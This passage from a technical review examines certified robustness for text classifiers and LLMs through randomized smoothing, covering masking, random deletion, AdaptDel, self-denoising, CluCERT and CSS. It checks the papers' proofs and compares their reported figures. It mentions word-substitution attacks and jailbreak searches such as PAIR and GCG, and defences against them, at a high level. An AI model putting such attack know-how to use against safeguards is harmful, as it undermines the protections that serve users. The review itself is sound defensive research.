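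The published bound is much smaller because the theorem multiplies $\beta\Delta$ by a further factor, $\alpha = 1/\binom{T}{k}$, the probability of drawing one particular mask when $k$ of a document's $T$ words are kept. But $\Delta$ already adds up the probabilities of all the masks that show a changed word, so the proof counts these probabilities twice.

A two-word document with one word visible in each copy refutes the theorem. Suppose both copies have a relevance score of 0, and the attacker replaces one word with another that scores 1 whenever it is visible. The average score rises from 0 to 0.5. In the formula, $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ are both 0.5 and $\beta$ is at most 1, so the rise should be below 0.25.

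For longer texts, the extra factor makes the bound almost zero. The test passages come from MS MARCO, a collection of real search queries and passages, where the passages average 58 words. If a copy keeps six of those words, there are about 40 million possible masks. The theorem divides the allowance for an attack by that number, so almost any lead would count as certified.

Liu and colleagues (2025) report certificates for more than 20% of the documents in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content. The faulty bound doesn't support this result. With six of 58 words visible and 17 changed, about 89% of the masked copies show a changed word. Without further information about $\beta$, a sound certificate would therefore need a lead of 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also estimate $\beta$ from random positions, which introduces the same error as in RanMASK.

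The attack results don't depend on the proof. The success rate of PRADA, an attack that substitutes words in documents, fell from 57.4% to 16.7%, while the usual measures of ranking quality fell by only 1% to 2% on MS MARCO. Masking seems to be a useful defence for search, but anyone relying on its certificates would first have to recompute them with a corrected bound.

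## Smoothing by random deletion for insertions, deletions and substitutions

Random masking can certify robustness to substitutions whatever the replacement words are, but its certificates don't hold if an attacker inserts even one word. If a spammer adds "truly" to a six-word message, every masked copy has seven positions, so even a copy that hides "truly" differs from every masked copy of the original. Deleting random words solves this problem because a copy that drops "truly" can also be produced from the original message.

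Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed smoothing by random deletion in *RS-Del* for malware detectors that process programs as sequences of bytes. The method deletes each token independently with the same probability, called the deletion rate, and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions on the shortened copies. Huang and colleagues (2024) adapted it to text classifiers as CERT-ED. The certificates cover every text within a given edit distance of the input, whether the attacker inserts, deletes or substitutes words.

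Deleting words at random protects against inserted words because a smoothing method only has to ensure that similar texts produce similar collections of copies. The method's edits don't have to be the same kind as the attacker's.

### What the copies of two texts have in common

Suppose the input is "a thin plot with superb acting", the deletion rate is 90%, and 97% of the copies get the label "positive" and 3% "negative". (Six words are far too few for such a high rate in practice, but they keep the example readable.)

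If the attacker inserts "truly" before "superb", 90% of the copies of the altered review drop "truly". The other words in those copies are still deleted at the same rate, so these copies have the same distribution as copies of the original. The remaining 10% of copies contain "truly" and could get any label. "Positive" therefore gets at least $0.9 \times 97\% = 87.3\%$ of the votes, and "negative" gets at most $0.9 \times 3\% + 10\% = 12.7\%$.

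An attacker does less damage by deleting a word. If the attacker removes "thin", every copy of the shorter review is also a possible copy of the original, one in which random deletion removed "thin". Such copies make up 90% of the original's. Even if they include all the votes for "negative", the share of "negative" votes rises only from 3% to $3\%/0.9$, or about 3.3%.

Replacing "thin" with "weak" is the most damaging edit. The copies of the two reviews have the same distribution only when random deletion removes "thin" from one and "weak" from the other, which happens 90% of the time for each. The probability of "positive" can therefore fall by ten percentage points, and the probability of "negative" can rise by ten.

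For any combination of edits, Huang and colleagues (2023) use a longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Suppose the original has to lose $a$ words to become this list and the altered text has to lose $b$. With a deletion rate of $p$, a label with vote share $v$ on the original has a share $v'$ on the altered text that satisfies

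$$p^{\,b-a}\,(v - 1 + p^{\,a}) \;\le\; v' \;\le\; p^{\,b-a}\,v + 1 - p^{\,b}$$

RS-Del needs only the lower bound. CERT-ED adds the upper bound, which limits how much a rival label can gain.

These bounds are valid but may be looser than necessary. The usual smoothing proof compares how likely each copy is to be generated from each of the two texts, which gives the largest radius that the vote shares can justify. Huang and colleagues (2023) considered that proof intractable for random deletion because many choices of words to delete can produce the same copy and edit distance is hard to analyze.

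### The certified radius and its ceiling

Among all attacks with $r$ edits, $r$ substitutions do the most damage. Each label's share can then change by up to $1 - p^r$, so the winning label must lead by more than $2(1 - p^r)$. If $v_1$ is a lower confidence bound on its share and $v_2$ an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the certified radius as

$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p} \frac{2 + v_2 - v_1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

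With $p = 0.9$, $v_1 = 0.97$ and $v_2 = 0.03$, the fraction is 0.53 and the logarithm is 6.03, so the radius is 6. After six substitutions, 53.1% of the copies contain none of the changed words. Each share can change by up to 46.9 points, so the label needs a lead of 93.7 points to stay ahead, and its lead is 94 points.

A seventh substitution would leave fewer than half of the copies unaffected, and then no lead is large enough for a certificate. Even a unanimous vote can't certify a prediction unless $p^r$ is above 0.5. The method can therefore certify at most 6 edits at a deletion rate of 90% and 13 at 95%, the same limits that masking has for long texts.

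Using the runner-up's share helps when there are more than two labels. Suppose one topic gets 80% of the votes and several others get at most 5% each. At a deletion rate of 90%, the CERT-ED formula gives a radius of 4, while RS-Del's rule, which requires the winning label to keep more than half of all the votes, gives only 3. With two labels, the two rules are identical.

### Which way the edits run

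The radius can be larger if the attacker can make only some kinds of edit. The table gives the conditions that follow from the bounds on $v'$, with example radii for a deletion rate of 90% and two pairs of vote shares.

| Edits the attacker may make to the certified text | $p^r$ must exceed | Radius at 97% to 3% | Radius at 80% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletions only | $1 + v_2 - v_1$ | 26 | 8 |
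| Insertions only | $1/(1 + v_1 - v_2)$ | 6 | 4 |
| Any edits | $(2 + v_2 - v_1)/2$ | 6 | 3 |

The tables in the RS-Del and CERT-ED papers appear to have the first two rows reversed, with the larger radius for insertions. Both papers count the edits that turn the other text into the certified one. In CERT-ED's spam example, the defender certifies the email received after the attacker has inserted two words. The radius is 3, so the original email, two edits away, must get the same label. If the attacker could only insert words, the larger radius would be correct here, because going back to the original means deleting words.

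Certified accuracy is measured in the opposite direction, from an unaltered test text to the versions an attacker could make of it, so the rows for insertions and deletions swap. A developer who overlooked this could claim protection against 26 inserted words, although 93.5% of the altered text's copies would contain at least one of them. The radius for arbitrary edits is the same in both directions.

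### Malware and uneven thresholds

Huang and colleagues (2023) tested RS-Del with MalConv, a convolutional network that classifies Windows programs as malicious or harmless. On Sleipnir2, a dataset compiled from public sources, the undefended network had a clean accuracy of 98.9%. The ceilings below follow from the formula.

| Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
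| 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes | 13 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 |

The median is at or just below the ceiling in every row, so the votes on a typical program were almost unanimous. Such high deletion rates work for programs because programs are very long. At 99.5%, the median radius is about 0.06% of the file, which suggests a typical length of around 250,000 bytes. A copy still contains more than 1,000 bytes, whereas a 230-word review would be reduced to about one word. High rates can reduce accuracy on programs too. On VTFeed, a second malware dataset, a rate of 99% lowered clean accuracy from 98.9% to 86.9%.

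A radius of this size can matter in practice. Many malware scanners use hand-written rules that look for particular byte patterns. When Huang and colleagues (2023) ran one widely used set of rules on programs from VTFeed, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule in 83% of matches, so an attacker could evade most of these rules with small edits. At a distance of 128 bytes, RS-Del had a certified accuracy of 91% on Sleipnir2.

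The ceiling applies when the label with the most votes wins. A malware detector mainly has to withstand attempts to make malicious files look harmless, so RS-Del can also label a file malicious with less than half of the votes. With a deletion rate of 99.5%, this raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

The same rule could help a spam filter. If 10% of the votes are enough to block a message and the deletion rate is 90%, a unanimous vote for "spam" would certify that label against 21 word edits instead of 6. Legitimate messages would then need at least 90% of the votes to get through, and their certificates could cover at most one edit. These figures are only calculated from RS-Del's theorem, since the CERT-ED experiments give every label the same threshold.

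### Results for text

Huang and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa on randomly shortened texts from five datasets. They used 1,000 shortened copies of the text for each prediction and 4,000 for each radius, with a confidence level of 95%. The table shows clean accuracy first and then the median certified radius in words.

| Deletion rate (ceiling) | AG News | IMDB | Spam emails | LUN | SatNews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
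| No smoothing | 94.84% | 93.47% | 98.02% | 99.16% | 94.22% |
| 50% (0) | 94.76% / 0 | 94.34% / 0 | 98.19% / 0 | 99.29% / 0 | 94.97% / 0 |
| 60% (1) | 95.07% / 1 | 93.16% / 1 | 98.49% / 1 | 99.33% / 1 | 96.53% / 1 |
| 80% (3) | 93.33% / 2 | 89.60% / 1 | 97.81% / 3 | 98.85% / 3 | 95.60% / 2 |
| 90% (6) | 91.72% / 3 | 88.26% / 2 | 97.81% / 6 | 98.28% / 6 | 93.18% / 5 |
| 95% (13) | 87.75% / 3 | 85.58% / 3 | 97.81% / 10 | 96.11% / 10 | 92.07% / 8 |
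| 99% (68) | 25.05% / 0 | 68.02% / 6 | 84.19% / 25 | 86.89% / 19 | 85.81% / 16 |

Deleting 60% of the words barely reduces accuracy on any of these tasks and slightly improves it on four of them. For spam and LUN (unreliable news), the radius stays at the ceiling up to a deletion rate of 90%. At higher rates, the base classifier gets too little text for a nearly unanimous vote, and the radius falls increasingly far below the ceiling.

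AG News stories average 38 words, so a deletion rate of 95% leaves about two words per copy, and the median radius stays at 3. At 99%, about two thirds of the copies of an average story contain no words, and accuracy is 25.05%, as expected from guessing among the four topics.

As with masking, IMDB has the smallest radii of the four datasets with longer texts. Its median radius of 6 at a deletion rate of 99% does not by itself show an improvement. It means that at least half of the reviews are correctly classified and certified against six edits, which a program that always gave the same label could also achieve. With 95% masking, for example, RanMASK had a median radius of 2 on IMDB even though its accuracy was 50.00%.

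### What it costs to cover insertions and deletions

Random deletion covers more types of edit than masking, with little sign of a loss in accuracy. Huang and colleagues (2024) compared CERT-ED with RanMASK at the rates they selected for each dataset. The median certified radii were equal on four datasets, and on SatNews the median was 8 words for CERT-ED and 7 for RanMASK. CERT-ED's clean accuracy was 0.2 to 2.0 points higher on every dataset except AG News.

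On AG News, RanMASK's clean accuracy was 0.6 points higher, and at a rate of 95% its median radius was 4 words against 3. Masks preserve the text's length and the positions of the remaining words, which probably helps the base classifier when few words remain. In a long text, however, hundreds of mask symbols may make classification harder.

Deletion also takes much less compute, because the copies are shorter. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card, certifying an IMDB review at a rate of 90% took 3.3 seconds with CERT-ED and 13.3 with RanMASK. Huang and colleagues (2024) estimate that certification took 250 A100 hours in total. Their times per text imply that certifying all five test sets at one rate takes about 50 hours with CERT-ED and about 170 with RanMASK.

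The speed distorts some of the attack experiments. CERT-ED did better than RanMASK on all five datasets against attacks that substitute words or change letters. On AG News, for example, its accuracy under TextFooler was 56.1%, compared with 48.5% for RanMASK and 22.1% without a defence. But CERT-ED did worse than RanMASK on AG News and IMDB against CLARE and BAE-I, which can insert words, even though, of the two, only CERT-ED's certificates cover insertions. Its accuracy on IMDB under BAE-I was 71.1%, compared with 81.9% for RanMASK.

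Each attack had a ten-minute limit, and a timeout counted as a success for the defence. The attacker could therefore try more alterations against the faster model. On AG News, CLARE made an average of 8,891 queries to CERT-ED and 4,253 to RanMASK.

A later experiment supports this explanation. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) limited every attack to 3,000 queries and allowed two hours. Under these limits, CERT-ED scored 69.0% and RanMASK 68.0% against BAE-I on IMDB. The earlier gap of more than ten points shrank to one point, which is not meaningful with only 200 reviews.

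### Adapting the deletion rate to the text

A single deletion rate leaves far fewer words in short texts than in long ones. At 90%, a 40-word story keeps about four words per copy and a 460-word review keeps about 46, probably many more than are needed to classify it. Yet at most six edits can be certified for either text.

The AdaptDel method of Huang and colleagues (2025) keeps roughly the same number of words from every long text. For a text of $n$ words, the deletion rate is

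$$p(n) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With a minimum deletion rate of 90% on IMDB, $k$ is 23. A review of average length, 231 words, has a rate of 90%. A 460-word review has a rate of 95%, which raises the maximum number of substitutions that can be certified from 6 to 13. Reviews shorter than average stay at 90%, because a lower rate could leave them without any certificate.

The ceiling now grows with the length of the text. When $k$ is small compared with $n$, $p^r$ stays above 0.5 for up to about $0.69\,n/k$ substitutions. A classifier that needs 23 words can therefore be certified against changes to at most 3% of a text's words. Reaching 10% would require a classifier that needs only about seven words.

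The proof becomes harder because an attacker who inserts or deletes words also changes the deletion rate. If a method keeps ten words on average and the attacker lengthens a text from 100 words to 110, the rate rises from 90% to 90.9%. The probabilities of copies that both texts can produce are then no longer scaled by a single factor. Each additional word a copy keeps lowers its probability under the longer text by a further 10% relative to the shorter one. A label that wins mainly on copies with many words could therefore lose more votes than the fixed-rate formula allows.

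Huang and colleagues (2025) repair the proof by assuming the worst case for which copies the votes came from. They group the shared copies by the number of words kept. To find the lowest possible vote share after the attack, they assign the label's votes first to the group whose probability shrinks most, then to the next group, until they have assigned all the votes that must fall on shared copies. This is a form of the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items of different weights and values. A similar calculation gives the highest possible share for the runner-up.

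Because the rate depends only on length, the result depends only on how many words the attacker inserts, deletes and substitutes. For six edits, there are 28 combinations to check. The program increases the number of edits until one combination fails. The printed procedure has the same off-by-one error as RanMASK's: it returns the number of edits that fails instead of the last number that passes. The experiments evidently don't have this error, because it would give every correctly classified text a radius of at least 1, and the average radii at low deletion rates are well below 1.

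A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length. For each group, it searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy stays above a target, usually 75%. The search took 8 to 12 hours on an A100 for each dataset.

The table compares clean accuracy and the average certified radius, where misclassified texts have a radius of 0. CERT-ED uses a deletion rate of 90%, and AdaptDel uses a minimum deletion rate of 90%. The Yelp task has five possible ratings.

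| Dataset | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 58.57% / 0.75 | 56.98% / 0.99 | 56.22% / 0.77 |
| IMDB | 88.26% / 2.35 | 87.99% / 2.86 | 88.06% / 2.77 |
| Spam emails | 97.81% / 5.03 | 97.73% / 6.25 | 96.93% / 12.35 |
| LUN | 98.20% / 4.94 | 97.88% / 5.65 | 95.09% / 10.69 |

AdaptDel increases the average radius by between 14% and 32%, with little loss of accuracy except on Yelp. AdaptDel+ more than doubles the average radius on the spam and LUN datasets but adds almost nothing on Yelp. Most of the improvement is in the longest texts.

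Huang and colleagues (2025) emphasise a different figure, an increase of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts that a median certificate covers. This compares AdaptDel+ with CERT-ED at a deletion rate of 90%, which isn't the best fixed rate for these datasets. In the 2024 results, CERT-ED at 95% covers far more texts on spam and LUN, and AdaptDel+ improves on it by only five to six orders of magnitude, roughly the effect of one additional edit for texts of this length. CERT-ED at 95% also has a clean accuracy about one point higher on both datasets. A higher rate is therefore worth trying before replacing a fixed-rate system.

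The adaptive methods save time. AdaptDel+ certified an IMDB review in 1.8 seconds, about half the time CERT-ED took, because it keeps fewer words from long reviews. Calculating the radius takes less than 5% of the running time, and classifying the copies takes nearly all the rest.

### The dispute over Text-CRS

Text-CRS, a framework that Zhang, Hong and colleagues published in 2024, also aims to certify more than word substitutions. It covers reordering, insertion and deletion too, by treating every change as a combination of moving words and altering their vectors. The smoothing shuffles the word vectors and adds a second kind of noise that depends on the operation. For deletions, it replaces randomly chosen vectors with padding, the filler that brings a short text up to the model's input length. For insertions, it adds Gaussian noise.

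Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that these certificates don't cover even one arbitrary insertion or deletion in a text of more than two words. A Text-CRS certificate covers an edit only if the total number of positions that words move is within a limit. If an attacker deletes the first word of a ten-word text that fills the whole input, the other nine words each move forward one position, and the empty place, now padding, moves nine positions to the end. The total is 18, but the limit is only 10 even when the vote is unanimous.

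The certificate does cover deleting the seventh word, which causes a total movement of only 6, within the limit. But a certificate for edit distance 1 has to cover a deletion anywhere in the text, because the attacker chooses the position.

The calculation for deletions assumes that the text fills the entire input. Deleting the first word of a 40-word text in an input with room for 256 words causes a total movement of 78, well below the limit of 256 for a unanimous vote. The proof therefore doesn't establish the claim for every text longer than two words. The limit itself may also be unnecessary, because if the shuffle makes every order of the whole input equally likely, the vote can't depend on word order and a certificate wouldn't need to limit movement.

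The case against the insertion certificate is stronger. An inserted word replaces padding or another word at its position, so the certificate must allow for the distance between the two vectors. Huang and colleagues (2024) calculate from the published values that the certified distance is shorter than the largest distance between two word vectors. The certificate therefore doesn't cover some words that an attacker could insert, however much padding the text has.

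Huang and colleagues (2024) left Text-CRS out of their experiments for these reasons. In 2025, Huang and colleagues repeated the criticism more cautiously, writing that certificates of this type "typically" fail to cover edit distance. Text-CRS may still be useful to someone who only needs protection against reordered words or small changes to word vectors, but its radii aren't comparable with those of CERT-ED.

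### A deterministic bound on the effect of each edit

Smoothing certificates always have some chance of error and require thousands of runs of the model. A network with a known Lipschitz constant for edit distance avoids both problems. The constant limits how much one edit can change the network's output. If one edit can reduce the winning label's lead by at most 1, and the lead is 2.5, no two edits can change the prediction.

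*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) uses this approach in LipsLev, a method for convolutional networks. These networks suit the approach because each window covers only a few neighbouring words. If each window covers five words and the network adds up the results, an inserted word appears in at most five windows and breaks up at most four existing ones. The other windows contain the same words as before, only shifted, so their contribution to the sum doesn't change. In a transformer, by contrast, an inserted word can affect the calculation at every position.

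The Lipschitz method's restriction to convolutional networks is a serious drawback, since much of smoothing's appeal is that it works with pretrained transformers. Huang and colleagues (2025) also say the Lipschitz method has significantly lower accuracy and certified robustness than randomized smoothing. It is more attractive when a small network is accurate enough and certificates must be deterministic or nearly instantaneous.

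## Certifying large language models

Smoothing is the only practical way to certify a large language model (LLM), and its proofs apply unchanged because they use only the model's labels. But smoothing is harder in practice with LLMs. Each random copy of the text requires a run of a very large model. The model must also classify texts with most of their words missing. Developers often can't fine-tune it for this because they lack access to the weights or the training would cost too much, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*. The vote also requires labels, but an LLM writes free text.

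### Turning generated answers into labels

An LLM can phrase the same refusal in hundreds of ways. If randomized smoothing counts every wording as a separate label, each may get only one vote. In *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) solve this with an oracle, a second model that assigns each answer to a category. They study models that take both images and text and add noise only to the image, but grouping answers into categories also works when the text is masked or shortened.

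The categories depend on the task. For content moderation, the oracle labels each answer harmful or harmless. For a robot, the oracle corrects typos in the output and matches it to a command on a fixed list, such as opening the gripper. For general questions, it compares each new answer with the earlier ones and adds a vote to an earlier answer that has the same meaning.

If the LLM and the oracle together count as the base classifier, the smoothing theorem applies without further assumptions. It then guarantees that the oracle's verdict stays the same, whether or not that verdict is correct. Seferis and colleagues want a guarantee about the answers themselves, so they correct for the oracle's mistakes. If $\underline{q}$ is a lower bound on the share of answers that the oracle puts in a category and $\epsilon$ is its error rate, they calculate a lower bound on the share that really belongs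 there:

$$\underline{p} = \frac{\underline{q} - \epsilon}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

For $\underline{q} = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives 0.944. It is correct if there are two categories, the oracle errs equally often in both directions, and $\epsilon$ is its exact error rate. But the paper introduces $\epsilon$ as an upper limit on that rate. If the oracle makes no mistakes, the true bound is 0.9, and the formula overstates it.

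Seferis and colleagues also prove that a defender who doesn't know $\epsilon$ can use $\underline{q}$ itself. This is safer, but it still requires the oracle to mislabel harmless and harmful answers at the same rate. Suppose 55% of the answers are harmful, and the oracle mistakes a tenth of them for harmless but makes no other errors. It then labels 50.5% of the answers harmless, although most are harmful. A defender who knows only that the oracle is wrong about at most 5% of all answers should subtract 0.05 from $\underline{q}$, which gives 0.85 in the first example.

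Grouping answers by meaning also makes the groups depend on the sample. The oracle might label answer A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but not A to C, so the vote count could depend on the order of the copies. A defender could avoid this by choosing a reference answer from one set of copies and counting the answers from a fresh set that match it.

The choice of labels can also make a defence look much better than it is. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, tested SmoothLLM, a defence that votes over copies with random character changes, on the chat model Vicuna. In one test with 30% noise, Vicuna recognised and refused 24% of the harmful requests and replied to the other 76% that it couldn't understand the question. Ji and colleagues counted these replies as failures of the defence. Counting them as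 harmless would have raised the success rate to 100%, but a user with an ordinary question might get the same reply.

### How much of the prompt is left

Random deletion can certify $r$ arbitrary edits only if more than half of the copies contain none of the edited tokens. For 20 edits, the deletion rate must satisfy

$$p_{\text{del}}^{20} > 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p_{\text{del}} > 0.966$$

At least 96.6% of the tokens must be removed, which leaves at most about 7 tokens of a 200-token prompt. With masking, if every copy shows the same number of tokens, at most 6 of the 200 can be visible.

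These limits are the same for every model, because they depend only on the chance that a copy avoids all the edits. A better model may guess the right label from seven tokens more often, but it can't recover information missing from those tokens. If a single phrase makes a long request harmful, most copies will not contain it.

The number of queries is a smaller obstacle than it seems. At a deletion rate of 97%, a certificate for 20 edits needs a vote share above 95.6%. If all copies get the same label, 67 copies are enough to establish that share with 95% confidence, and ten would still certify 9 edits. Seferis and colleagues similarly find that certification with Gaussian noise can use 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than the usual 10,000 to 100,000 with little loss of radius.

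Certification takes many more copies when the vote is close to the threshold. If the true share is 96%, an even chance of certifying the same 20 edits requires about 7,000 copies. Every copy must also include the instructions. If these are 500 tokens long, 1,000 copies of the shortened prompt total about half a million tokens, almost all of them instructions.

Classifying damaged text is the harder problem. Ji and colleagues applied RanMASK to Alpaca, an instruction-following model derived from Meta's LLaMA, without any fine-tuning. Masking only 5% of the words lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 84% on SST-2 and from 85% to 82% on AG News. These differences are imprecise because the test used only 200 texts. Still, RoBERTa fine-tuned on masked text lost only about one point on AG News when 80% of the words were masked, and its clean accuracy of 94% was well above Alpaca's. For ordinary topic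 classification, a small fine-tuned model is therefore both more accurate and easier to certify.

### Self-denoising

Self-denoised smoothing uses the LLM to fill in each masked copy of the input. The prompt gives instructions to replace every mask with a suitable word and keep the sentence natural, and it includes completed examples. The LLM then classifies the result in a second query. This avoids fine-tuning but doubles the number of queries. When the masking rate is 70% or more, the method removes the masks instead, because with so few words left, the LLM may generate a sentence with a different meaning.

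The masking theorem still holds after the repair step because, as in MaskPure, the model that fills the gaps receives only the unmasked words. But Zhang and colleagues (2023) follow RanMASK's certification procedure, so their certificates have the same flaw in the choice of $\beta$.

Both papers use Alpaca, 500 copies per text and 100 test texts from each of SST-2 and AG News. They measure the radius as a percentage of the words, from 1% to 10%. When up to 5% of the words can change, they report certified accuracy 11.5% higher than RanMASK's on SST-2 and 26.3% higher on AG News. These must be relative improvements, because with 100 texts a difference in percentage points would be a whole number.

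The smallest percentages cover no edits at all in most of these texts. An average SST-2 sentence has about 20 words, so a limit of 4% doesn't allow even one word to change. A 40-word news story reaches one word only at 2.5%. The masking rates that worked best on validation data show the effect clearly:

| Share of words that may change | Words in an average text | Best masking rate, RanMASK | Best masking rate, self-denoising |
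|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 4% | 0 | 10% | 30% |
| SST-2, 5% | 1 | 80% | 70% |
| SST-2, 10% | 2 | 80% | 90% |
| AG News, 2% | 0 | 20% | 50% |
| AG News, 3% | 1 | 70% | 70% |
| AG News, 10% | 4 | 90% | 90% |

The best masking rate rises to at least 70% once the certificate must cover even one changed word. At those rates, self-denoising deletes the masks instead of having the LLM fill them in. For texts of average length, the LLM's infilling therefore contributes nothing to any certificate that covers at least one changed word. The improvement over RanMASK comes from deleting the mask symbols, which Alpaca was never trained to process.

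Filling in the masked words seems to help against attacks. With 5% masking, a rate at which no certificate is possible, self-denoising had 66% accuracy under the TextBugger attack on AG News, compared with 50.5% for Alpaca alone and 53% for RanMASK. On SST-2, it scored 55.5%, only slightly more than SAFER's 54%.

Ji and colleagues also used the method to protect Vicuna-1.5-13B from jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. When a jailbreak search called PAIR targeted the defended model directly, Vicuna recognised and refused up to 68% of the requests, compared with 28% without a defence. The test covered 50 harmful requests with ten copies each and masking rates of at most 30%, so the result is also evidence about one attack and not a certificate.

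### Filtering copies by meaning

CluCERT avoids the extra queries by replacing words with synonyms from a list. It then discards the copies whose meaning seems to have drifted. An embedding model turns each copy into a vector, a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors, and only the largest group gets to vote. *CluCERT* reports average certified radii for GPT-3.5 with 1,000 copies per text:

| Dataset | RanMASK | Self-denoising | CluCERT without clustering | CluCERT |
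|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1.24 | 1.38 | 1.51 | 1.58 |
| AG News | 2.78 | 3.08 | 3.38 | 3.51 |
| GSM8K | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

Clustering adds at most 0.13 words to the average radius. The method is about 6.8 times faster than self-denoising, mainly because the LLM doesn't have to fill in the gaps.

CluCERT's proof already fails because its replacement words depend on the hidden words, and its filter adds another error. If 700 of 1,000 copies vote "positive" and the filter discards 250 of the 300 that vote "negative", the share for "positive" rises from 70% to 93%, but the formula still accounts only for the changes an attack could cause among all 1,000 copies. If the filter keeps 40% of the copies and an attack affects 20% of all copies, the affected copies could make up half of the remaining votes. The attack could also change which group is largest.

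*CluCERT* includes a theorem that clustering increases the certified radius. The theorem assumes that clustering raises the correct label's vote share and lowers every other label's, which is what needs to be proved. Even under this assumption, the radius may not grow, because it is a whole number and the theorem's formula rounds the increase down, possibly to zero.

Before sampling, CluCERT also asks the LLM to rank the words by importance and keeps only a fixed number of them. The certificate applies to this shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where changing one word could alter the ranking and so replace several words in the shortened version. A valid certificate would have to cover the ranking step too.

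*CluCERT* reports an average certified radius of 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, which is not credible as protection against arbitrary changes. It defines a radius of 1 as covering any change to any one word, which includes changing "five apples" to "six apples". A sound masking certificate would require more than half of the copies to hide "five" and still lead to the right answer. For most problems that is impossible, because the answer depends on every number. CluCERT's copies may still lead to the right answer because the method chooses each replacement with the hidden word in view, so the number could survive or be easy to guess.

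### Certified Semantic Smoothing

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, fine-tune the model to classify incomplete prompts, a step the other LLM methods avoid. Their smoothing method, Certified Semantic Smoothing (CSS), divides the input into fixed parts, such as the system's instructions, and the user's text, which an attacker can change. Each copy of the input keeps all the fixed tokens and a random subset of the user's tokens.

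CSS hides a token by preventing every later token from attending to it. The remaining tokens keep their positions, and the input doesn't need mask symbols that were absent from the model's training data. If the fixed instructions come first, the program can process them once and reuse the stored result for all copies. Blocking attention and reusing stored results both require control over how the model runs, so a customer with only text access can't do either.

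The fine-tuning hides a random share of the tokens in each training prompt and teaches the model to give the correct safety label anyway. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct this way on 80% of the 520 harmful instructions in AdvBench. They then drew 100,000 copies of each prompt and used a 99.9% confidence level. The experiments included 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench. All the certification runs together took about 450 hours on H100 GPUs.

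Let $\rho$ be the chance that a copy shows none of the changed tokens. The theorem certifies a label if its lower vote share $\underline{p}_A$ and the other label's upper share $\overline{p}_B$ satisfy

$$\underline{p}_A - \overline{p}_B > 1 - 2\rho$$

But the proof arrives at a different condition:

$$\underline{p}_A - \overline{p}_B > 2 - 2\rho$$

The condition in the proof is the correct one. With two labels, the printed condition amounts to $\underline{p}_A > 1 - \rho$. An attack can take away a share of up to $1 - \rho$ of the votes, so the printed condition guarantees that the label keeps some votes but does not guarantee a majority.

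If each copy keeps 70% of the user's tokens and the attacker changes one, the changed token appears in 70% of the copies, so a unanimous vote for "harmful" could fall to 30%. Yet the printed condition would certify any vote share above 70%. The paper's own worst-case model, which switches its answer whenever a particular token is present, is a counterexample to the printed theorem.

The table below compares the reported median radii with the largest radii each condition allows when all 100,000 copies vote the same way, whatever the prompt's length. Cheng and colleagues use MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure how much ability the model retains.

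| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Limit, printed condition | Limit, proved condition | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 90 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 30% | 21 | 26 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 13 | 0 | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | 7 | 0 | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | 4 | 0 | 68.3% |

At the recommended rate of 70%, the proved condition allows no certificate. Even the faulty printed condition can't produce the reported median of 8, let alone the average of about 14.6 that the paper reports elsewhere for the same rate. The paper also gives two accuracies on harmless questions at this rate, 94.1% and 67.9%, and describes both as MMLU results. Without an explanation of these figures, the claimed certified accuracy of 73.5% against five changed tokens deserves no weight.

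The certificate covers only token substitutions, because the proof compares the two prompts position by position, although Cheng and colleagues say the attacker may also insert or delete tokens. They also call the certificate deterministic, although it depends on a random sample.

CSS may still be a useful defence. It reduced the success rate of GCG, an automated jailbreak attack, from 84.2% to 1.2%, and this measurement doesn't depend on the theorem. A lower threshold for blocking could also make some certificates possible, as in RS-Del's malware detector. If each copy of a 200-token prompt keeps 30% of the tokens, and the filter blocks the prompt whenever more than 5% of the copies look harmful, a unanimous vote would certify "harmful" against eight substitutions. This would be practical only if less than 5% of a harmless prompt's copies looked harmful.

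### Measuring how far a token moves

A certificate based on the number of changed tokens treats replacing "film" with "movie" the same as replacing it with "bomb". To account for the difference, *Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing*, presented at ICML 2026, uses a method called DCRS, which keeps a random subset of the tokens and adds Gaussian noise to their embedding vectors. Its certificate depends on both the number of changed tokens and the distance their vectors move.

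Adding noise to the token vectors, as well as masking tokens, can limit how much a changed token affects the vote. Suppose one changed token is visible in 30% of the copies. With masking alone, all of those votes could change, so the label's total share could fall by 30 percentage points. If noise is added and the change moves the token's vector by only one standard deviation of that noise, the noisy vectors before and after the change overlap considerably. The label's share among those copies can then fall by at most 38.3 points, which lowers its total share by at most 11.5 points.

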